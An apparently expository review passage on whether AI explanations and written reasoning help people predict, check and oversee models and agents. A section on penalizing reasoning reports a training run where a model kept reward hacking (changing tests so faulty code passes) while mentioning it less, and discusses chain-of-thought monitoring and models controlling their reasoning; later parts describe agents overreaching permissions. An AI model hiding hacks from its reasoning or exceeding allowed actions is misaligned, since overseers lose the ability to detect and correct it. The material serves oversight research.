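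On average, participants were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. That is about 5% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The best participant scored 48%. People with a background in science or engineering did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI often or spent longer on a question.

Pooling the answers helped only a little. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was correct 10 times (40%). (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Random guessing would get 10 or more of the 25 right about 7% of the time, so it isn't clear that the majority did better than chance.

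The average also hides a large difference between the models. People were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen3-32B, which is worse than guessing. Qwen's text seems to have led readers to choose the wrong sentences. However, the gap might be rather different with new questions, because there were only about 25 per model and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between questions.

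### What deleting a sentence can miss

The sprint example shows a weakness of the deletion test. The 60 meters appear in both the problem and the restatement, so the model can still get the number from the problem after the restatement is deleted, even though it may well have used the restatement the first time. When two pieces of text contain the same information, deleting either one alone may not change the later sentence, and the test then shows no dependence on either.

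The model can also write a different sentence without changing its solution. Without the remark about breaking the problem down, the model might have given the length of a sprint one sentence later and still reached 540 meters. The test would count the remark as important even though it affected only the order of the text.

The test has to leave out the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would write that sentence again if the researchers deleted it. The test therefore misses the dependency that readers would often find most natural. It also measures only how written text influences other written text. If the model works out 3 × 3 × 60 internally before it writes any of the steps, deleting sentences will not reveal that.

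So participants may have understood the reasoning better than 29% suggests. Levy and colleagues call recognizing these dependencies a necessary condition for reading the text as an account of the model's process, since someone who is wrong about them can't tell which information the model relied on. That is a good argument against treating the text as an explanation of the computation, but a weaker one against using it to predict behavior. Both models solved every problem, so participants could have predicted all the final answers by doing the arithmetic themselves.

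### Predicting answers to related questions

A model's explanation of one answer should help people predict its other answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test called *counterfactual simulatability*. A counterfactual is a related question the model could have been asked instead.

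The test has four steps. The model answers a question and explains its answer. Language models then write related questions to which the explanation seems relevant. People read the explanation and decide whether it implies a particular answer to each related question, using their own general knowledge only to fill gaps. Finally, the researchers put the related questions to the model and calculate the *precision*:

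precision = implied answers that match the model's actual answers / all implied answers

A question doesn't count if the explanation implies no answer to it. For example, the explanation that pigs can eat meat because they are omnivores implies nothing about whether pigs can use chopsticks.

The precision of GPT-3.5's explanations was about 77% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For GPT-4, it was 81% when the model reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. In one failure, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it said no. Chen and colleagues also tested explanations of which of two replies people would prefer. Precision was higher (85% to 93%), but GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people.

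It is hard to tell how much the explanations helped in predicting the models' answers, because nobody made predictions without them. The models answered 76% of the original yes-or-no questions correctly. If the related questions were about equally hard, someone who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer to every related question might have matched the models' answers nearly as often as the predictions made with explanations did.

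Most importantly, separate ratings of how factually correct and logical the explanations seemed had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although raters agreed with each other moderately well (0.388). Chen and colleagues therefore warn that training a model to produce explanations people approve of may not make its behavior easier to predict.

### Tests since 2025

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and the newest follow-up study with human participants still used GPT-4. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing comparison, in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

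| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The improvement is 14 extra correct answers across the 700 questions in the results table. That could easily be due to chance, or to practice, since the explanations always came second. The difference is too small to support Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations help people anticipate the model. Confidence rose much more, which resembles the overconfidence of people who tried to identify the Ms. Pac-Man agents' goals. Explanations worked best when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

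Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. Hong and Roth used two language models as predictors, and explanations by three different models raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker predictor and 15 for the stronger. Some of this gain may come from the predictors attempting more questions, since they could decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as a person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Results from language models are therefore a poor guide to what human readers would do.

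This matters because the largest recent test had no human readers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted each model's judgment of a similar case that differed in at most two details. The researchers applied the same formula as the earlier base-rate correction, using prediction accuracy without explanations as the base rate. The explanations achieved between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement, depending on the model. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves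 that an outside observer lacks.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors were wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The explanation was easy to read and sounded principled, but anyone who believed it would have predicted the swapped case wrongly.

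A model's reasoning can also help with prediction without revealing anything particular to that model. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth had a language model predict how three small models would answer questions about a passage. Its predictions for two of them, Mistral and Qwen, improved by an average of 20.3 percentage points when it read the reasoning of the model it was predicting, and by 18.2 points when it instead read the reasoning of the third model, Llama. A different model's reasoning therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of that benefit probably came from information about the question, such as that the passage didn't contain the answer.

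In the same experiment, more fluent explanations were less useful for prediction. A fixed template that quoted the sentence with the most influence on a model's answer improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When another language model rewrote this kind of evidence as fluent prose, the improvement was only about 2 points. The rewriting may have removed details that the predictor needed.

### Readable reasoning and useful reasoning

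Training a model to get right answers can make its text harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found this with grade-school math in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, and tried to correct it with a training game. A smaller model, the verifier, learned to judge whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, was rewarded for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. Each round of training gave the verifier new misleading solutions to learn from.

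The researchers then had people check the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the training had used a small model as the reader instead of a person. They judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. Neither result shows whether people could predict what the prover would do with a new problem.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) later tested whether readable reasoning is also the best kind for a model to learn from. The researchers trained four smaller models separately on four kinds of reasoning about the timing of events: DeepSeek-R1's original reasoning, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and short texts that a program had assembled from the relevant facts. Three of the four models were most accurate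 after training on R1's original reasoning, while the program's texts produced some of the worst results.

People had nearly the opposite preference. A hundred participants, 25 for each kind of text, rated five examples. R1's reasoning scored around 3.4 out of 5 on questions such as whether participants could follow each step, while the program's texts scored between about 4.6 and 4.9. They also found R1's reasoning much more mentally demanding (4.65 compared with 2.31).

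Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning text to improve performance and write separate explanations for people. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It measured how useful the text was for training other models, which may differ from how useful it was to R1 while solving the problem. R1's reasoning was also much longer than a summary, so the smaller models had more text to learn from. Participants rated how well they could anticipate the next step but never had to predict one.

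*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes measuring readability without ratings, by giving a weaker model part of a stronger model's reasoning and testing whether the weaker model can finish the task. The method also measures length, repetition and changes of direction. It is a reasonable way to compare many models with few resources, but it would need checking against people because human and simulated readers often disagreed in Hong and Roth's study.

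### Penalizing what a model writes

If a developer penalizes a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop writing about it but continue to cheat. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, describes an example involving *reward hacking*. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, such as by changing a test so that a faulty program passes.

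In a small training run, separate from any model that Google released, a penalty for hacking also affected the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see what an overseer would make of this, suppose the model hacks 100 of every 1,000 solutions at the start, and that hacks increase by the same 26% as the suspicious features:

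| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Hacking would have grown by 26%, but a count of only the hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by about 10%. The reasoning would also have become less reliable as evidence of good behavior. Among solutions whose reasoning didn't mention hacking, the share that were hacks would have risen from 1.2% to 5.0%.

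Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. But there was only one small run of each kind, and training runs can differ by chance.

By the end of training, the reasoning had become a less complete account of what the model was doing. Readability ratings would not have detected this, because the penalty did not necessarily make the text harder to read. A programmer might have found it as clear as before, and less alarming.

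### Detecting misbehavior without a full account

Reasoning text can still be useful for oversight despite these results. After training with the penalty, the model still mentioned 63.6% of its hacks. An overseer who reads a model's plan to change a test has good reason to stop the model, even if they can't tell which earlier sentence led to the plan. Participants in the study by Levy and colleagues might have noticed such a plan even if they had failed every question.

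Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when a task is hard enough, a model may need to write down intermediate steps because it can't do all the work internally. A multi-step plan to misbehave could then appear in its written reasoning, even if much of the computation doesn't. Monitoring is therefore more promising for complicated misbehavior than for a simple shortcut, which a model could take without writing about it.

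Incomplete text is also better at revealing a tendency than at catching every instance. If a model omits 36.4% of its hacks at random, the chance that it mentions none of five hacks is 0.364⁵, or about 0.6%, so a developer who reads enough of the reasoning would almost certainly learn that the model hacks. But omissions may not be random. A model might mention the kinds of hacks that its training never penalized and omit the kinds that were penalized, and then reading more of the text would help much less.

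The argument also depends on models not shaping their reasoning to suit the reader. Cheng reports that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test didn't exist yet. A model with this ability might never use it to hide anything, but because it could, an overseer should give an admission of cheating much more weight than the lack of one, and should compare the text with what the model did, such as the changes in an agent's action log.

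## Proxy tasks compared with real decisions

Most people in the experiments so far did proxy tasks, such as guessing a game character's next move or a language model's answer to a related question. The results are useful for oversight only if explanations that help people guess also help them decide whether to approve or stop an agent. The most direct evidence on this question comes from studies in which people judged meals, card payments and news articles rather than agents.

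### The fat content of meals

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tested the same two kinds of explanation on a proxy task and a real one. A simulated AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI recognized. The AI was wrong about six meals, and a careful reader could often see why. In one case, it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

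In the proxy experiment, 183 online workers saw each meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 workers made their own decisions about the meals without knowing the true fat content. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations got examples for half of the meals and ingredient lists for the other half. The proxy task took about 7 minutes and paid $2, while the real one took about 10 minutes and paid $5.

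| | Proxy task | Real task |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation more people trusted | Examples (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Explanation more people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Overall accuracy | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% with examples, 41% with lists | 63% with examples, 48% with lists |

People's ratings favored examples in the proxy task. In the real task, they trusted and preferred ingredient lists, even though they were significantly better at overruling the AI's mistakes when they saw examples (p = 0.01).

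Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results on proxy tasks may not predict results on real ones. The accuracy figures support this, because the 15-point gap did not appear in the proxy task. However, the accuracy results did not reverse between the two tasks. A designer who chose examples because people liked them in the proxy task would, by luck, have made the better choice for catching errors.

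The proxy scores were also low, at 64%. People knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right, though they may not have known how accurate it was. These scores give little reason to think that either kind of explanation taught them how the AI worked.

In the real task, people were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The gain from adding explanations is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test treated each person's 24 answers as independent. If each person's answers had a correlation of only 0.02, the gain would not be statistically significant. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did about as well as the AI alone.

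Buçinca and colleagues think the difference between the tasks comes from effort. People who have to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, but people making their own decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. Eleven volunteers, mostly graduate students, then did the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred examples, as most people had in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and had a different background than the earlier participants. If talking did have this effect, asking overseers to describe their reasoning during a study could change the behavior the study is meant to measure.

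### Professional fraud analysts

Online workers judging photographs have little at stake. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on fraud analysts doing their usual work for an online retailer. The retailer uses a model to score each purchase for fraud. Its system approves most low-scoring purchases and declines most high-scoring ones, and the analysts review the rest.

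Three analysts reviewed 500 past purchases in each of seven conditions. They could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. Three common explanation methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, each listed the six features that most influenced the score. One placebo condition listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

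Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose. With the weights they chose, the formula is:

loss = (0.8 × legitimate sales declined + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all legitimate sales)

A legitimate $100 sale counts as $400 because the customer may return. Declining it costs $80 on average, since the customer may pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent $100 sale costs $300, which includes the lost goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

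| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Frauds caught | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 76.6% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 82.2% | 51 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 81.9% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 80.9% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 83.2% | 58 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 82.7% | 56 s |
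| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 29.9% | 81.2% | 62 s |

None of the three methods significantly improved decisions compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower. Yet analysts said they were sure of their decision more often with real explanations, by over 10 percentage points.

Accuracy was a poor measure of success here. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, so approving everything would have been about 85% accurate, better than the analysts managed in any condition. But if frauds and legitimate sales had the same average value, approving everything would have lost about 13% of possible revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition. The score improved accuracy by 5.6 points but barely changed the revenue lost, because it mainly prevented analysts from declining legitimate sales, which loses less money than approving fraud.

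The study can't rule out a real benefit or a real harm. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so even the drop in the share of frauds caught, from 49% to about 39%, could be due to chance. The analysts also saw the conditions in stages, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations as the study went on. The average times include an assumed ten minutes for every purchase passed to a senior colleague. Those assumed minutes account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved and 6 of the 16 seconds that TreeSHAP added.

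An earlier study with the same retailer and analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), had found instead that explanations significantly improved accuracy. But it raised the share of frauds to 50%, removed the option of passing on a purchase and counted all mistakes equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. The new measure can't fully explain the different results, because explanations didn't improve accuracy in the second study either. Using real experts and real data is evidently not enough if the mix of cases and the scoring are artificial.

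### Matching papers to reviewers

Some of the same researchers began their next project with a proxy task. Scientific journals and conferences use software to help find suitable reviewers for each paper, by scoring how closely a candidate's past work resembles it. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced reviewer matching with a task that anyone could do. Participants had three minutes to read a short summary and choose which of three news articles it described, and they saw a similarity score for each article.

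The 271 participants were in five groups, and each person answered 16 questions. On the 12 hard questions, the articles covered the same topic and differed only in details, and the highest-scoring article was right only a third of the time. One group saw just the scores, while the other four also saw highlighting in the articles.

| Highlighting | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
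| SHAP, showing what influenced the score | 35.2% |
| Key sentences from a summarizing program | 36.7% |
| Passages similar in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

Each kind of highlighting made a significant difference, including another version of the last method, which looked for shared words and also helped. With SHAP, people did barely better than guessing, yet most people in every group with highlighting said that the highlighting helped.

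SHAP may have done badly because it shows why the software gave an article its score, while participants needed to know whether the article contained every detail in the summary. In one example, SHAP did not clearly highlight the rising rivers that distinguished the right article about a volcano from the wrong ones.

This proxy is closer to the real decision than guessing an AI's answer, because people choose a match for themselves. But each question had one right answer, which the researchers sometimes ensured by adding a detail to the summary. In practice, several reviewers may suit a paper, or none may, and a good match depends on expertise that similar wording may not reveal. Kim and colleagues did not test the highlighting on people who assign reviewers, so it is unknown whether their result applies to real assignments.

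### What an explanation is worth

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to define the value of information such as an explanation. It is the expected payoff of the best decision with the information, minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it:

value = E_z[max_a E[u(a, s) | z]] − max_a E[u(a, s)]

Here z is the explanation, a is an action such as approving or stopping, s is the unknown truth, such as whether a robot will hit someone, and u is the payoff. In the first part, the overseer sees the explanation and then picks the best action, and E_z averages the results over all possible explanations. In the second part, the overseer has to pick a single action for all cases.

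Suppose a robot will cross a hospital ward 100 times, and 20 of the crossings would end in a collision. A safe crossing is worth 1, a collision costs 20, and stopping the robot is worth 0. Without an explanation, approving everything gives 80 − 400 = −320, so the overseer should stop every crossing. Now consider three charts that flag crossings as risky:

| | Chart A | Chart B | Chart C |
|---|---|---|---|
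| Collisions flagged | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Safe crossings flagged | 4 of 80 | 12 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Best possible prediction accuracy | 88% | 88% | 80% |
| Best decision when not flagged | Stop | Approve | Approve |
| Value over 100 crossings | 0 | 68 | 40 |

Always predicting a safe crossing would be right 80% of the time. Chart A raises this to 88% but doesn't improve the overseer's result. Of the 84 crossings it doesn't flag, 8 would end in a collision, so approving all 84 would give 76 − 160 = −84, and the overseer should still stop every crossing. Chart B also allows 88% accuracy, but every crossing it leaves unflagged is safe, so the overseer can approve those and gain 68.

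Chart C doesn't improve predictions. Only a third of the crossings it flags end in a collision, so "safe" is still the best guess for each one. But it identifies 40 crossings that the overseer can approve without risk. A researcher who tested only predictions would choose Chart A over Chart C. Amarasinghe and colleagues argued in a 2022 version of their paper that being able to predict a model's output is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for making better decisions with its help. These charts show how both could be true.

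Chart A's value also depends on the penalty for a collision. If the penalty were 5 instead of 20, approving the crossings that the chart doesn't flag would give 76 − 40 = 36, and the chart would be worth 36.

These figures assume an overseer who knows the risks and always makes the best decision. Guo and colleagues prove that if such an overseer could already see everything the AI saw, an explanation calculated from the same information would add nothing. Explanations can still help real people, who may not notice all of that information or know how to use it. Researchers measure this by comparing people's average payoff with and without the explanation. Unlike the value to an ideal overseer, this difference can be negative, as it was when the SHAP highlighting lowered accuracy.

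In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends two checks before testing an explanation on people. Researchers should first calculate how much an ideal decision-maker would gain by using the details of each case. They should then have people make decisions without the explanation, to measure how much useful information those decisions leave out. If either amount is small, even a perfect explanation can't help much.

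Guo and colleagues applied these checks to two older experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information beyond people's own judgments, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did poorly without explanations, so they had more room to improve. Heat maps of important words improved accuracy by 10 points, but heat maps of random words improved it by 7, so most of the benefit may not have come from showing people which words were important.

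### The case for proxy tasks

Testing real decisions is expensive. Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe the logistical problems of the fraud study in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* Only three analysts were available to participate, and they had to take time away from their regular work. By contrast, Kim and colleagues recruited 275 people at a base payment of $3.15 each, or about $870 in total, plus bonuses of up to 50% of the base payment. The low cost of proxy tasks also means researchers can afford to test many trained agents instead of one or two.

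Researchers also have more control in proxy tasks. They can insert faults and set how often the faults occur, and they know the right answer to every question. With real decisions, the right answer often stays unknown. For example, if an overseer stops a robot, nobody finds out whether it would have hit someone.

Kim and colleagues defend their matching task as a "first-pass test" of which methods are promising. If people can't use an explanation when the task is simple and they are paying attention, they will probably do no better on a busy hospital ward. SHAP would have failed such a test for matching documents, which would have made it unnecessary to try it on professionals.

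This reasoning holds only if the proxy requires the information that the decision requires. Otherwise, it could lead researchers to reject something like Chart C. Finding no difference in a proxy task is also weaker grounds for rejection than finding clear harm. Buçinca and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between examples and ingredient lists in their proxy task, but the choice between them mattered in the real decision task.

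An even cheaper test replaces the participants with a model. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trains the model on the information participants would see, including the explanation, and measures how well it predicts the right answer. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tried this on the fraud data. The simulated analysts lost 7% to 10% of possible revenue with explanations and about 10% with only the score, and the differences were within the margin of error. This result agrees with the human study.

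The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. Both studies mostly failed to find differences, which is common with small samples. The simulated analysts also saw the full purchase details. By Guo and colleagues' argument, with enough training data they would gain nothing from an explanation calculated from those details, whether or not it helped people. The simulated analysts also predicted the human analysts' decisions on individual purchases no better than the original fraud score did.

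### When a proxy result should carry over

A proxy result is more likely to hold for a real decision if the question resembles that decision. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) accepts simplified tasks when resources are limited, but recommends that they capture what the real use requires. Someone working with an AI needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, the paper points out, and asking people to guess its output doesn't test whether they know this. For the hospital robot, "Would you let it make this crossing?" is therefore a better question than "Will it step left or right?"

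Scoring in a proxy task should match the real stakes. If a collision is 20 times as bad as a safe crossing is good, participants should lose 20 times as much for approving a crossing that ends in a collision as they gain for approving a safe one. They should also see collisions about as often as real overseers would, because people who expect a collision in half of all crossings will be more suspicious than people who expect one in a thousand. If collisions would then be too rare to measure, researchers can include more of them and adjust the results for their real frequency, but they can't adjust as easily for the extra suspicion.

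Participants should have knowledge and time similar to a real overseer's, and be just as free to ignore the explanation. A test that forces people to study a chart can show that the chart is usable, but not that a nurse with other patients to care for will use it.

Even a carefully designed proxy task needs to be checked against real decisions. Researchers could test several explanations on both and see whether the explanations rank in the same order. Two explanations are too few, because the rankings would match half the time even if the proxy were unrelated to real decisions. With five, the chance of a accidental match falls to 1 in 120, provided that the real differences between explanations are large enough to measure. If the rankings matched, researchers could use the cheaper proxy task to screen later explanations for the same kind of decision.

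## People overseeing language-model agents

Someone who oversees a language-model agent has to judge a long series of actions, often after returning from other work, rather than a single case such as a meal or a card payment. Researchers have recently begun to test people on this directly by showing them an agent's log, its finished work or a request for permission, and asking whether to accept it. Developers have also published data on how people supervise agents in everyday use.

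### Checking a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser for tasks such as ordering food and comparing prices. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's standard log shows its plan, a description of every action, and screenshots.

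In the first study, participants ran the agent on three assigned tasks and could change its plan or take over the browser. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant believed from the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two.

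Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the second study tried out three kinds of summary. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, together with the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests. Converted from percentages, the results were:

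| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 |

Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants' comments are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

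A reasonable process is poor evidence that an agent's answer is right, because many errors occur within a step. In the first study, for example, the agent had to find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site and usually failed because it didn't scroll down to the section that listed them. A summary such as "opened the appetizer page and collected the tuna recipes" would read the same whether or not the agent had scrolled. People may have done worst with the flowchart because it focused most on process.

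For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the log, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard log and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are not in the paper but follow from its averages.

| | Standard log | New display |
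|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, a measure in standard deviations that is adjusted for small samples. Accuracy barely changed (g = 0.18), and people caught no more errors with the new display. They did catch errors faster (g = −0.65), although the 95% confidence interval includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12). Across all answers, the time saved was smaller (g = −0.29).

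The most worrying change was that people who missed an error were much more confident with the new display than with the standard log (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the standard log, people who accepted an answer were noticeably less sure when it was wrong, and an overseer could have used that doubt as a reason to look again. With the new display, they were about equally sure of right and wrong answers. The confidence comparison rests on only 11 missed errors per display, and the interval was calculated as if answers from the same person were independent.

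The checklist may have caused this overconfidence. The researchers wrote it by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, overseers saw a green check mark.

### Faults in code that passes its checks

Programmers can run an agent's work as well as read it, which should make errors easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the last two, it had a silent fault but passed every check. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

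People found and fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault.

They had rarely been idle. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with canceled charges. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each task, and their counts show where the 43 failures came from:

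| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognized the fault but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In most failures, people never tested the faulty part of the code. Counting people's checks would not have revealed this, because they made extra checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. People spent longer on tasks when they fixed the fault than when they didn't (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but some of that time presumably went into the repair.

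Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. People fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between (p = 0.046). The second group had only six people, and its 9% rate is far below the roughly 39% fixed when the silent fault came before the visible failure in a round. If the effect of the visible failure had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, so chance or differences between the people could explain much of the drop. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) offers some support for the general idea,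 since its participants became less willing to grant an agent access to data after it had made mistakes.

### Judging risky actions

Besides catching mistakes such as a wrong ticket price or a missing refund, overseers have to stop dangerous or unauthorized actions. Three experiments from 2026 tested whether people stop such actions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 pass to an airport lounge. The first group decided whether to allow each action. In the second group, a language model approved 8 actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 that overreached,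 to the person. The third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Overreaching actions approved when asked | Overreaching actions blocked in total |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything | 40% | 60% |
| Model decides some, person the rest | 46% | 54% |
| Person's own rules | 67% | 40% |

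The rules gave the least protection because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the assistant's requests. Some approvals were harmless, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed and many travelers would welcome. The pattern remains without that action, with approval rates of 32%, 40% and 61%. Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules, which makes the comparison less reliable than a fully randomized one. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

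Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, commissioned a much larger test, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Partway through a session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, 1,053 paid testers had to approve or reject a permission request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more earlier requests.

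An automatic check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that this is better than constant requests for approval but points out that the other 11% would still get through. Anthropic published the test to explain why it was making auto mode the default, but doesn't report how often the check blocked safe commands. That figure is needed to judge how well the check separates dangerous commands from safe ones, because a check that blocked every command would also stop all the dangerous ones.

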